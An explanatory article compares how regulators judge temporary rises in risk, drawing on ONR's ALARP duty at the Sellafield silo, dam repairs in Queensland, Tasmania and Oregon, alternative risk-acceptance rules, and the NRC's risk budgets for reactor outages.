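The usual remedy for an unacceptable risk is to stop the activity, but a silo full of radioactive waste stays hazardous even when no work is being done there. ONR may let such a risk continue if the operator has no reasonable way of reducing it in the short term and has a clear plan for reducing it later.

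ONR sometimes allows work to proceed even though the operator has not fully shown that the risk is ALARP, if the shortfall is small enough that refusing permission would be disproportionate.

### What can change when the hazard cannot

Digging under a dam without weakening it is impossible, but the digging is only one of the things that determine how many people are likely to die:

expected deaths ≈ accident rate × duration × people exposed × share of them whom warnings and rescue fail to save

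Halving all four would cut the expected deaths to a sixteenth. The fact that a hazard is fixed is therefore very little evidence that planners cannot reduce the risk.

- **Duration.** A second shift, rehearsals and spare parts on site all shorten the dangerous phase. Working faster can also cause mistakes, in which case the accident rate rises and may cancel the gain.
- **Timing.** At the dam, summer work avoided the spring rise in the reservoir. Elsewhere the best time may be a planned shutdown, or a period when specialist staff are available.
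- **Number of people exposed.** Site managers can keep unneeded staff away, move offices out of the flood path, or do the most dangerous hour's work at a time when few people are near.
- **Reversibility.** Crews can open a small section and close it before starting the next. An operator can also keep the old system working until the new one has proved itself.
- **Monitoring.** Instruments reduce risk only if someone has decided in advance which reading will stop the work, and if stopping helps.
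- **Emergency plans.** A warning that empties half the town before the water arrives would halve the deaths from a breach without making the dam any stronger.

The length of a job affects which safety measures are worth paying for. A permanent wall costs the same whether the danger lasts three months or thirty years, so it may look disproportionate for a brief danger. With a night watchman or a temporary evacuation, both the cost and the benefit build up by the day. If round-the-clock monitoring is worth its cost during a two-year danger, it is also worth its daily cost during a two-week danger of the same intensity.

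### The Pile Fuel Cladding Silo

Emptying Sellafield's Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, which McFadden calls the Legacy Silos, involves all these judgements. A fire there could damage the structure and endanger nearby hazardous buildings. In 2013 Sellafield Ltd paused the project because costs were rising rapidly and nobody was sure that the plan would work. The company blamed an overly restrictive safety culture, reliance on complex engineering, and poor relations between the organisations involved. ONR changed its own approach the following year, after concluding that its procedures had held back work on the most dangerous buildings.

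McFadden describes three options by how risk changes over time. If nobody acts, the risk climbs as the building decays and eventually becomes intolerable. If the operator acts as fast as possible, the risk jumps to a level that is probably intolerable, then falls sooner than under the other options. If the operator acts with controls, the risk still rises, but the peak is lower and the improvement comes a little later. He favours acting with controls because acting as fast as possible fails to make the short-term risk ALARP.

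The curves have no figures on them, so they cannot show whether a control removes more danger from the work than the delay it causes adds. If a control is justified only when it does, the approach before 2013 was probably too cautious, though the evidence comes from the operator and the regulator, which both had reasons to want faster work.

Several later decisions meant accepting one danger to avoid another. The building was too weak for retrieval machinery to sit safely on top, so Sellafield Ltd built a separate structure alongside and cut a door into each compartment. Since the doors breached the containment, the company put more effort into limiting the harm from a leak or fire, partly by improving emergency arrangements. It also added a commercially available fire detector and a powder extinguishing system, because the silo had until then relied heavily on argon to prevent a fire.

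When crews began using water jets in 2015 to cut the steel plates that blocked the waste, they sampled the gas and controlled the amount of water to keep any resulting hydrogen too dilute to ignite. Planners had also wanted to avoid crane lifts over such a crowded site, but the alternative would have given workers a much larger dose of radiation, so they chose a limited number of controlled lifts.

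McFadden reports that ONR accepted the decision to store the waste before treating it. Steel boxes in a modern store make it harder for a fire to spread between batches, and letting staff examine the waste as it comes out should make it easier to design a treatment. To limit surprises, the plan was to empty part of one compartment first and use what the crew learned on the others.

McFadden lists eight factors that ONR considers when it judges changes like these.

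| Factor | What it meant at the silo |
|---|---|
| Risk remaining after the change | Waste in separate boxes in a modern store, probably for a long time |
| Short-term risk to workers and the public | Disturbed waste, air getting in, crane loads, and argon that could suffocate workers |
| Risk to society if the hazard is left alone | A growing chance of fire and, eventually, a building too weak to empty safely |
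| How far the engineering falls below good practice | Breached containment, water near reactive waste, and postponed treatment |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Poor records of the contents and unknown structural strength |
| How far the case relies on a short time at risk | Quick, simple methods, since every delay prolongs the danger |
| Balance between equipment and procedures | More reliance on operators and emergency crews |
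| Overall justification | A safety case showing that the rise is needed for a larger reduction later |

ONR's 2024 framework lists seven factors but gives them no weights, so two careful inspectors could disagree about the same facts. The list has no separate entry for short-term risk, and ONR compares the remaining risk with its numerical levels. The balance between equipment and procedures probably deserves the most suspicion. Relying on people is quicker than designing a machine for every step, but tired people make mistakes, and they have many chances to do so on a long project.

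McFadden regards the silo as early evidence that the new approach works. When he wrote in 2020, however, Sellafield Ltd had installed the retrieval equipment but had not yet commissioned it with radioactive material. His evidence therefore covers faster preparation but not the most dangerous stage, which was still to come.

### One task or the whole programme

A method can be right for a programme even if it would be the wrong choice for one task by itself. Suppose that cutting the plates with a water jet carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fire, and that a tool available in two years would carry a tenth of that. The new tool would be better for the cutting alone. But if the silo has a 2 in 10,000 chance of a serious fire in each year that it stays full, waiting two years for the tool would add 4 in 10,000 to the risk while reducing the risk from cutting by 0.9 in 10,000.

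McFadden calls this reasoning "programme ALARP". It means judging each task by its effect on the whole effort, and it justifies skipping a precaution only if the precaution would cause a harmful delay. Gas sampling takes little time, so the decay of the silo would not justify skipping it.

ONR has since become wary of the phrase because operators have used it, along with "global", "holistic" and "dynamic" ALARP, to bring limited budgets and national priorities into ALARP cases, where they do not belong. It wants operators to set out such matters separately. ONR still accepts that a short-term rise in risk has to be judged in the context of the long-term reduction, so its objection does not affect the water-jet argument. An operator can argue in an ALARP case that waiting would make the silo more dangerous, but not that the government would rather spend the money elsewhere.

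Where a programme's long-term benefit can legitimately be used to justify a temporary rise in risk, a sound case includes a comparison of that benefit with the combined risk of all the tasks still to come. If a programme consists of forty tasks and each adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, together they add about 1 in 250. Every task might pass if compared with the benefit separately, because the same benefit would be counted each time.

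### The dispute over excessive caution

The pause at Sellafield was an early sign of a wider complaint that the ALARP duty makes people too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), set up by the UK government to review nuclear regulation, concluded in its interim report that operators and inspectors often lose sight of when to stop reducing risk. Operators choose expensive designs to win approval at the first attempt, and they rarely challenge ONR because a dispute causes delay and may damage their reputation. A precaution that one company adopts for convenience can then become good practice for the next. The taskforce called this a ratchet and noted that the standard rises without anyone actively deciding to raise it.

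*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, from the taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton (2025), gives examples from the assessment of a Japanese-designed reactor. Some inspectors objected to the position of its fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense. In another case, the designers added costly air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection.

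These examples are hard to check, since Fingleton did not publish the evidence behind them, partly so that people could speak openly. They also mostly concern small risks at new plants, and a filter that achieves almost nothing is a poor guide to what an operator should spend on a silo that might catch fire. The criticism applies to temporary rises in risk mainly where caution leaves people exposed to a greater risk, as it seems to have done at Sellafield.

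Fingleton also criticised the dose of radiation below which ONR stops pressing for improvements, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year for a member of the public. ONR derives it by dividing a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million by an assumed 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

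Supporters of the target reply that it only tells inspectors when to stop. Fingleton answers that operators and regulators treat it as a goal in practice, which is plausible given that ONR calls it a "Basic Safety Objective". His comparison with ordinary exposure is less decisive. On ONR's assumption about the harm from small doses, 2.7 millisieverts carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above the limit for risks that an employer may impose on the public. The comparison would show that the target is too strict only if that assumption overstates the harm, as some critics believe. If the assumption is right, people already live with more radiation risk than regulators would let a company add.

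Two days after the final report, the UK government issued *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles it had drawn up with industry and regulators. *Ways of Working* emphasises that reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable is different from minimising it at any cost. Under the principles, operators and inspectors should look at a facility as a whole, reuse earlier decisions where circumstances match, and accept rough estimates where those are enough. They should also consider whether a risk would be hard to distinguish from those of everyday life when deciding if "enough evidence is enough". The principles add no new requirements, so they will help only if people start taking the proportionate approach they were already allowed to take.

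The UK government went further in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, with a consultation by the summer and final changes intended by the end of the year. The government also planned an expert panel on tolerable risk and new ONR guidance by December, but no change to the legal dose limits. Another planned law would let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth, the kind of national interest that ONR had said it could not judge. The Nuclear Industry Association's *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report* had welcomed the taskforce's proposals as a way to make projects faster and cheaper. This support was to be expected, because the association represents the companies that pay for the precautions.

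Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that a legal definition could matter outside the nuclear industry, because the same test is used throughout health and safety law. A number set by Parliament could settle arguments like the one over the £100,000 pumping system. It would have helped less with the silo, where the operator had to compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting and did not know exactly what was inside.

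## Other rules for accepting risk, applied to the same case

Britain's ALARP duty is one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Engineers and regulators also compare new systems with old ones, set a fixed limit on risk, weigh costs against benefits, or forbid any increase. These rules can give different answers about a repair that raises risk temporarily before reducing it.

The dam from the 20-year example shows where these rules differ. Its chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year as it stands, 4 in 10,000 a year during a six-month repair, and 1 in 100,000 a year afterwards. Several of the rules concern one person's chance of death, so the comparison assumes a resident who lives so close that a dam failure would certainly kill them.

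### At least as safe as the old system

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") is a French railway rule. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than an existing one that does a similar job (*Different types of risk analysis*, 2018). French law contains a version called GAME ("overall at least equivalent"), which a decree of May 2003 introduced for urban guided transport, such as metros and trams. STRMTG, the French agency that oversees the safety of these systems, cites a 2017 decree as the basis for the present duty in its guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). The agency has since extended its guidance to automated road transport in *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025).

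The word "overall" leaves designers some freedom. A new metro could have slightly more dangerous doors than the old one if its brakes were much safer.

The repaired dam passes because it is ten times as safe as the old one. The dam with an open excavation is four times as dangerous as the old one and would fail the test. But the 2003 decree applied the duty to a "new system", so GAMAB most naturally covers only the finished dam, not a half-dug embankment. The repair would also pass if "overall" were stretched to cover the whole 20 years. Under either reading, the rule gives the builders almost no reason to make the six months safer. The rule also depends heavily on how safe the old dam was. If the old dam had a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, a new one with a 1 in 200 chance would be good enough.

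### Limits that ignore the old system

The German rule called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) avoids that weakness by comparing a system's risk with ordinary mortality. The rule appears in the 1999 edition of the European railway standard EN 50126. It starts from the death rate of children aged about 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, because people are exposed to many systems at once.

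The repaired dam only just meets this cap. The old dam exceeds it tenfold and the open dam fortyfold, so neither the dam's present state nor the only way of improving it is acceptable under MEM.

Other industries set fixed limits in different units. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which draws on older industries to advise AI developers, cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. The old dam is exactly at the British limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year. In the year of the repair, the nearby resident's chance of death is

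0.0004 × 0.5 + 0.00001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0002

or about 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. If the regulator averaged the risk over three years instead of one, the figure would drop to 0.75 in 10,000 and the repair would pass.

The case comes closer to meeting HSE's proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people or more. The rate during the work is 1 in 2,500, but the total for the first year is about 1 in 4,900, just over the limit. The small excess matters little, since HSE itself doubted that the figure was valid for dams.

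Fixed limits are more useful for showing that a dam needs repair than for deciding whether the repair may go ahead. Seqwater, the public authority that supplies water to south-east Queensland, used one to show that the dam at Lake Macdonald needed repair. Its *Six Mile Creek Dam Safety Upgrade Project* (2019) puts the dam's risk just above the "limit of tolerability" set by the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), so Seqwater had to act. *Reclamation's Approach to Construction Risk Analysis and Risk Assessment* warns that charts designed for long-term risk are not necessarily informative about risk during construction.

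Koessler and colleagues point out that setting a limit in advance makes it harder to talk oneself into a convenient answer, but also gives people a reason to produce low estimates. In the dam example, an engineer could meet the one-year limit by estimating the rate during the work at 1.9 in 10,000 instead of 4 in 10,000, and the estimate would be hard to prove wrong.

### Costs and benefits

A project passes plain cost-benefit analysis if its benefits exceed its costs, without the extra weight that ALARP gives to safety. The US Congress wrote an early version into the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allowed federal flood works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs.

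Suppose that a failure of the dam would kill 900 people, as in the trench example, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. Over 20 years the repair reduces the chance of failure by 0.0016, which is worth about £2.9 million. The temporary rise counts in the sum as a cost of £270,000, because it adds 0.00015 to the chance of losing £1.8 billion. So the repair should go ahead if it costs less than £2.9 million.

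That is not much money for work on a dam. ANCOLD reported a price of A$24 million for one Queensland upgrade. The answer also depends on the time horizon. Over 100 years, the same repair would be worth about £16 million. Still, of all the rules here, cost-benefit analysis treats a temporary rise most simply. It counts six months of higher risk as a monetary cost, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, whoever receives it. People who object to this usually object to counting benefits "to whomsoever" they go.

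### Precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective prevention when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Some campaigners and scientists favour the stricter version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

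The Rio version supports repairing the dam, because uncertainty about how weak the old dam is does not justify waiting. The stricter version blocks the repair, because no builder can prove that an open embankment is harmless. It does not support leaving the dam alone either, since the owner cannot prove that the old dam is harmless.

The precautionary principle works best when one option is clearly the cautious one, such as not releasing a new chemical. With a decaying structure there may be no such option, and people still have to compare two dangers.

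### A flat ban at Ewen Maddock Dam

The simplest rule forbids any increase in risk. Hams, Millard and colleagues report that Queensland's dam regulator does not allow a dam's risk to rise above its existing level during construction. They describe what engineers did to comply at Ewen Maddock Dam, an earth embankment 10.5 metres high and 724 metres long. Bostock and Sutherland report that more than 1,000 people are at risk downstream and that the dam's consequence category is "Extreme".

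Seqwater wanted to put a filter inside the embankment to let seepage through without letting it wash soil away. The site was so cramped that crews could only do this by digging into the downstream face. The digging made a flood over the top more dangerous, and it made the bank more likely to erode from within or slide.

The main countermeasure was to lower the lake to about 60 per cent of its capacity. Six siphons drew water past the dam by gravity, at up to about 10 cubic metres a second. Planners chose the lake level and the size of the siphons together, using the probabilities of different inflows. A lower lake leaves more room for floodwater but less water for households and wildlife. Bigger siphons can hold the level down through heavier rain.

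The engineers also set lake levels that would trigger planned actions, and included the contractor's crew in the plan because they would probably notice trouble first. Crews worked along the bank in a "rolling front" to limit how much of it was open at once. According to ANCOLD's *Upgrade work progressing well at Ewen Maddock Dam* (2020), the siphons helped them do much of the work in the dry season. Queensland Audit Office's *Water 2021* (2021) records that this stage took a year and finished three months early.

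Finishing the work without an accident does not prove that the risk stayed level, because the dam would almost certainly have survived even if the work had quadrupled the risk to 1 in 2,500 a year. It is easier to argue that the ban changed the design, since without it a contractor might well have dug the same excavation beside a fuller lake.

Ewen Maddock was also a fairly easy case because it holds only 0.7 per cent of the water in the regional supply network. Lang, Stephens and colleagues point out in their account of an upgrade at Tarago Reservoir that lowering the lake at other dams can waste a great deal of drinking water. They also criticise the common practice of meeting the "no increase" target by lowering the lake until a flood is no more likely to overtop the works than it was to overtop the old crest. If an intact dam has a 10 per cent chance of failing when water flows over it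 and a half-built one has a 50 per cent chance, the risk of failure from overtopping would be five times as high, even though overtopping is no more likely.

At Dee Dam in Tasmania, the owner decided that lowering the lake was impractical because of power production, the environment, cost and stakeholders' wishes. Topham, Southcott and Cubit describe how crews dug into the dam in 2008 with the lake full, relying on analysis and other precautions. The crews finished successfully but had to respond to potential dam safety incidents during the work.

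The wording of the rule varies even within Australia. ANCOLD's guidelines, as Baker, Ladiges and colleagues summarise them, require the risk to be no greater than before the works unless the owner can show that this "cannot reasonably be achieved". The *Dam Safety Management Guideline* (2024) from Queensland's Department of Regional Development, Manufacturing and Water is looser still. It lists "consideration of changing dam safety risk during construction activities" among the things planners should attend to. A Queensland owner who met only that wording could accept an increase in risk after considering it.

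### "Do No Harm"

The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which builds and runs many American dams, lists "Do no harm" as a principle in a bulletin on designing dams and levees (USACE, 2022). The principle sounds like the Queensland ban. If it covers the construction period, nearly every major repair would break it.

The Corps answers that question for 13 dams in Oregon in the *Willamette Valley System Operations and Maintenance Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). Under "Do No Harm", the "final implementation" of the chosen plan cannot increase the risk from any dam. But the document accepts that building fish-collection structures would probably mean digging next to dams and altering their foundations, which could increase the risk. It does not forbid such an increase, but requires engineers to assess and reduce the danger during design and construction.

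In the Willamette Valley, the principle applies to the finished work, and the temporary rise in risk falls under a separate and weaker duty to assess and mitigate. The Corps has since replaced its 2022 bulletin with one that covers "all phases of work", according to USACE, but designing with risk in mind at every phase does not rule out an increase during any of them.

### The verdicts

| Rule | Finished dam | Six months of work | May the repair go ahead? |
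|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Passes; ten times as safe as before | Fails if tested separately | Yes |
| MEM, 1 in 100,000 a year | Just passes | Fails; 40 times the cap | No, unless temporary work is exempt |
| Individual limit, 1 in 10,000 a year | Passes | Fails; first-year average about 2 in 10,000 | No over one year, yes over three |
| Societal limit, 1 in 5,000 a year | Passes | Fails; first-year total about 1 in 4,900 | No, by a very small margin |
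| Cost-benefit analysis | Counts as a benefit | Counts as a £270,000 cost | Yes, if the repair costs under £2.9 million |
| Precaution, Rio version | Prevents serious harm | No separate test | Yes, if cost-effective |
| Precaution, strict version | Hard to prove safe | Fails | No, but leaving the dam alone fails too |
| Flat ban on increases | Passes | Fails; four times the old rate | Only if the rate falls by three-quarters |
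| ANCOLD's guideline | Passes | Fails unless the owner shows good reason | Yes, with that proof |
| "Do No Harm", as in Oregon | Passes | Outside the rule; assess and reduce | Yes |

The finished dam passes every rule that has a clear test. Almost the only difference between these rules is whether they require the six months to pass a separate test.

### What a ban protects and what it can cost

The argument for a ban is that people living below the dam during the work face four times their usual danger, and some will move away before the repair makes up for it. Koessler and colleagues note that a rule for accepting risk usually reflects an ethical view which its users rarely state. A ban puts each person's claim not to be put in more danger ahead of the overall balance of costs and benefits, which is what cost-benefit analysis puts first.

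A ban also changes what engineers look for. An owner who only needs a plan less risky than doing nothing can stop at the first one found. Under a ban, the same owner has to find a way to cut the rate during the work from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If lowering the lake did that without slowing the job, the 20-year risk would drop from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 4,100. This pressure to find a safer method is probably the best thing about a ban, and its value does not depend on any view about rights.

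A ban limits the rate of risk but not its duration, so it allows a slow repair that never exceeds the old rate, even if the total risk is higher. If a compliant method took five years, the 20-year total would be 0.0001 × 5 + 0.00001 × 15 = 0.00065, about 65 per cent more than the total for the six-month repair that the ban forbids. The compliant method is safer over the 20 years only if the owner can finish it within about 2.2 years from today. If there is no compliant method and the owner gives up, the total is 0.0020, about five times the total for the six-month repair.

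Lake Macdonald shows how long such projects can take. In 2019 Seqwater planned about two and a half years of construction, starting in August 2020, with the lake almost empty. It later declined to award the contract because the cost had risen well above the approved budget. By April 2025 it had a new plan, described in the Queensland Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning's *Six Mile Creek Dam Safety Upgrade project Coordinator-General’s change report* (2025). The lake would stay 42 per cent full instead of 5, to protect the water supply and wildlife, and construction could take up to five years. According to Seqwater's *Temporary cofferdam complete as Lake Macdonald Dam upgrade reaches major milestone*, demolition of the old dam was due to begin in April 2026.

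Money caused that delay, not the ban on increases, but a delay endangers people downstream whatever its cause. In the 20-year example, a five-year delay adds 0.00045 to the risk, three times as much as the work itself adds.

Defenders of a ban can reply that increasing a risk is different from failing to reduce it. That distinction matters for a stranger, but much less for a dam's owner. Queensland's standard conditions make the owner responsible for the dam's safety at all times, including years without construction. Most residents who stay for more than about two years also gain from the repair, so a strict ban would often deny people a reduction in their own risk. The case for a ban is strongest where the people exposed gain nothing.

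### Exceptions, payment and evacuation

An exception like ANCOLD's keeps most of the pressure on engineers, because the owner has to show that no reasonable plan avoids an increase. Its weakness is the word "reasonably". Baker and colleagues observe that owners typically cannot take a reservoir out of service during an upgrade, partly for commercial reasons. The owner of Dee Dam gave production and cost among its reasons for keeping the lake full, and nearly any owner could do the same. A narrower exception would disregard lost revenue and allow an increase only if the best compliant plan led to more total risk than the proposed one. In the example, an owner would have to show that every compliant plan would take longer than 2.2 years to finish.

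Compensation can make a justified increase in risk fairer. The nearby resident bears an extra 0.00015 chance of death, which at £2 million a life comes to £300. Paying all 900 people that amount would cost £270,000. If the owner paid by the month, at £45,000, it would also have a reason to finish early. But the payment itself doesn't reduce the danger, and it is no use to someone who drowns. The £2 million figure is meant for comparing safety measures, and a particular person might not accept the extra risk for £300. Whether residents can refuse is a question of consent. If a rule bans any increase in risk, paying residents does not satisfy it.

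Evacuating 900 people for six months would prevent 0.18 deaths on average, a benefit valued at £360,000. At, say, £1,000 per person per month, it would cost £5.4 million, or 15 times the benefit. That is hard to defend even with a disproportion factor of 10, and moving frail people has its own dangers.

It makes more sense to evacuate only when the water is high. In the trench example, about half of the springtime risk came from reservoir levels with a probability of only 1.2 per cent. If the same pattern held here and everyone left in time, residents would seldom have to move, and their risk of death during the work would halve. The first-year figure would be close to the limit of 1 in 10,000. The plan would still break a flat ban on increasing risk, since the rate during the work would be twice the old one, but also lowering the lake somewhat might bring the rate back down to its old level.

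How far evacuation counts towards compliance depends on what the law restricts. At Lake Macdonald, Seqwater considered buying the homes most at risk and improving its warnings instead of repairing the dam. It ruled this out because the dam would still have failed to meet legal requirements, which include a minimum size of flood that it can pass. If a ban applies to the chance that the dam fails, evacuating the town doesn't help the owner comply. If it applies to the chance that people die, the owner can comply by moving them, although their houses would still be exposed to flooding.

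## Limits on how high the risk may go and how long it may last

A regulator that allows a temporary rise in risk still has to limit it. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, relies mainly on judgement. Operators justify each period of higher risk, and inspectors decide whether the justification is good enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies more on a numerical limit. It accepts a small total increase in the probability of an accident, which can come from a large rise in risk lasting a few hours or a smaller one lasting several days.

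### Time at risk in Britain

ONR is revising its safety assessment principles. Inspectors now use the 2014 edition and guidance on ALARP that ONR issued in October 2025. The 2026 draft, which would replace the 2014 edition, covers time at risk in principle RF.2. ONR took comments on the draft until 18 September 2026 and, according to its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), aims to publish the final version in December. The numerical risk levels may also change, because ONR (2026) intends to update them once the government's expert panel on tolerable risk has reported.

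ONR's October 2025 guidance describes three situations. Risk may rise temporarily during a plant's working life, for example when crews disconnect a safety system for maintenance. Safety margins may erode as a plant approaches closure. Risk may also rise during decommissioning, as it does at Sellafield. The draft keeps the last two situations but limits the first to non-routine work, such as an unusual repair after an unexpected fault.

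The operator must still reduce the risk to ALARP in every situation. ONR expects the operator's assessment to cover how high the risk goes, how long it lasts, how it is divided between workers and the public, and how the short-term risk compares with the long-term risk.

An operator may not justify a higher risk by its short duration alone. A brief exposure keeps the total risk down, but it doesn't show that the crew has taken every reasonable precaution, and the work may take longer than planned. ONR tells inspectors to be cautious when an operator keeps extending the period of higher risk because it hasn't finished the work that would bring the risk back to normal.

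An operator also may not rely on averaging the danger over a longer period. If the risk is otherwise negligible, a fortnight at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year averages about 1 in 26,000 a year over one year and 1 in 260,000 a year over ten. The people nearby face the same danger during the fortnight whichever figure the operator reports.

ONR also objects to operators changing how often they do something just to improve the yearly risk figure. Suppose each crane lift at a waste store carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident. The risk is 1 in 10,000 a year at ten lifts a year, and half that at five. But emptying the store takes 50 lifts, so the total risk from lifting is 1 in 2,000 either way, and the slower pace leaves waste in the building for ten years instead of five.

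Before the work starts, planners have to consider how they could reverse it, or otherwise regain control, if something goes badly wrong. A crew can often reconnect a safety system within hours, but if it has cut through a wall, it needs a faster method than rebuilding, such as a cover that seals the opening. ONR also expects planners to consider temporary emergency arrangements and to monitor the plant closely enough to know whether the assumptions in the safety case (the structured argument that the plant is safe enough to run) still hold.

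### Plants near the end of their life

The owner of an ageing plant may argue that an upgrade is not worth its cost for the few years that remain. ONR may accept this if the closing date is "irrevocably fixed", typically no more than ten years away, and the remaining life is short compared with the plant's design life. The operator also has to monitor the plant carefully, update its ALARP case with current data, and keep the risk below the level ONR regards as unacceptable.

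A movable closing date would create a loophole. Suppose an upgrade costs £1 million and prevents harm worth £80,000 a year, after applying the disproportion factor. With ten years left, the benefit is £800,000 and the operator can leave the upgrade out. If the operator extends the plant's life by ten years at the end of that period, the remaining benefit is again only £800,000, even though the upgrade would have been worth £1.6 million over the full twenty years. An operator that was always ten years from closing would never have to pay for the upgrade. Repeated extensions of a short repair can have the same effect, because each extension looks too short on its own to justify a costly precaution.

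Ten years is also a long time for a rise in risk that people call temporary. A risk just below the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to almost 1 in 1,000 over a decade. The conditions on monitoring and updating the case therefore matter more than they would for a week-long repair.

An owner who wants to put off dismantling a dangerous plant usually cannot satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) just by describing the danger as temporary.

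### The American budget

An American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list equipment that must be working. If a required pump breaks down or a crew takes it apart for maintenance, the operator has a set "completion time" to restore it, and normally must shut the reactor down if that time runs out. An operator can support a request for a longer completion time with the method in NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.177. The figures below come from that edition, which NRC replaced in January 2021 with *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2*. In 2026 NRC was reviewing all of its regulations.

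The method measures the chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down:

added probability = (rate with the equipment out of service − normal rate) × time out of service in years

The NRC regards an added risk of less than 1 in a million as small for a single outage. It uses a tighter threshold of 1 in 10 million for a large early release, an accident in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety.

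For a one-off extension, both figures can be ten times as high if the operator takes effective steps to reduce the added risk. For example, it might test the backup pump before disconnecting the main one, or postpone other work on related equipment. Precautions that the operator's case already relies on do not count.

The NRC chose these figures to match NUMARC 93-01, the nuclear industry's maintenance guide. Under that guide, crews can use normal work controls if a planned job adds less than 1 in a million to the risk. If it adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, they have to take extra steps to manage the risk.

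Suppose that a reactor normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year, and that the rate rises to 1 in 10,000 while a safety system is out of service. If the repair takes 72 hours, the calculation is

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × 72 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.00000074

or about 7 in 10 million. (A year has 8,760 hours.) The repair is within the budget of 1 in a million, and the crew could take up to 97 hours before exceeding it. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000 a year instead, the budget would last about nine hours, and a 72-hour repair would overspend it eightfold.

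| Core-damage rate during the outage | Time to use 1 in a million | Time to use 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 4 days | 41 days |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 9 hours | 3.7 days |
| 1 in 100 a year | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
| 1 in 10 a year | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |

A budget for the total risk does not by itself limit the rate. An operator could stay within the budget while running the reactor at a risk of 1 in 10 a year for five minutes. Few people would want that, because one more fault might be enough to cause an accident, and a five-minute job can easily take an hour, which would use eleven times the budget. NUMARC 93-01 has long advised operators to think carefully before they deliberately let the momentary rate go above 1 in 1,000 a year.

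### Tracking the risk during the work

Two outages that each add little risk can be dangerous if they overlap. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it in an emergency. With one pump out of service, the core-damage rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, and with both out it is 1 in 100. Two separate 72-hour repairs would add a total of about 1.5 in a million to the probability of core damage. If the second repair began 12 hours before the first ended, they would add about 15 in a million, ten times as much.

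For this reason, the NRC does not accept a low risk figure alone. The operator must also restrict the most dangerous combinations of outages, for example by forbidding work on one pump while the other is dismantled. It also needs a programme for assessing the state of the whole plant before and during the work, and again if something else breaks.

Some operators use a live risk monitor for this, a computer model of the plant that recalculates the accident rate whenever staff record that equipment has gone out of service or come back. The monitor can account for unexpected failures during the job, which a plan written beforehand cannot. In the earlier example, a crew that is 48 hours into its repair has used about half of its budget and has 49 hours left. If a generator then fails and raises the core-damage rate to 1 in 1,000 a year, the rest of the budget will last only four and a half hours.

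ONR mentions live risk monitors and closer inspection of the plant in its draft as ways to track the risk. The monitors are probably most useful at a reactor, where engineers have already modelled thousands of pumps, valves and switches. A silo with poorly recorded contents is much harder to model, so its operator may learn more from gas sampling and temperature readings.

A monitor also leaves out any danger that is not in its model. The NRC requires the model to cover, at a minimum, accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor is producing power. Operators may assess earthquakes and other outside hazards without putting a number on them. They also need procedures for plant conditions that the model does not cover, which could easily arise during an unusual repair.

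### Splitting one long exposure into many short ones

An operator can get around a limit on single outages by splitting the work into several. Suppose the safety system in the example needs 36 days of work. Done in one outage, the work adds about 9 in a million to the chance of core damage, nearly nine times the ordinary budget. If the operator divides it into twelve outages of 72 hours, each adds only 0.74 in a million and stays within the budget. The total is still about 9 in a million, which nearly doubles the reactor's normal risk for the year.

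The NRC acknowledges that technical specifications do not usually limit how often equipment may go out of service. For a permanent change to a completion time, it therefore requires a second test that measures the change in the plant's yearly risk, given the expected number of outages. That test would detect the twelve outages if the operator forecast them honestly.

The yearly test does not apply directly to a one-off extension, since the plant's long-term risk stays the same. The NRC expects an operator requesting several changes to assess their combined effect. This is easy to enforce when the requests arrive together, but harder when the operator asks for one extension now and another months later.

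A running total would be harder to evade. If every outage in the past twelve months counted towards a limit of 5 in a million, the operator could have six 72-hour outages but not a seventh. But some outages make the plant safer. Crews take pumps apart partly to find worn components before they fail, and NRC notes that calculations usually leave this benefit out. An operator close to the limit might put off needed maintenance. A running total therefore works better if it triggers a review than if it forbids further work.

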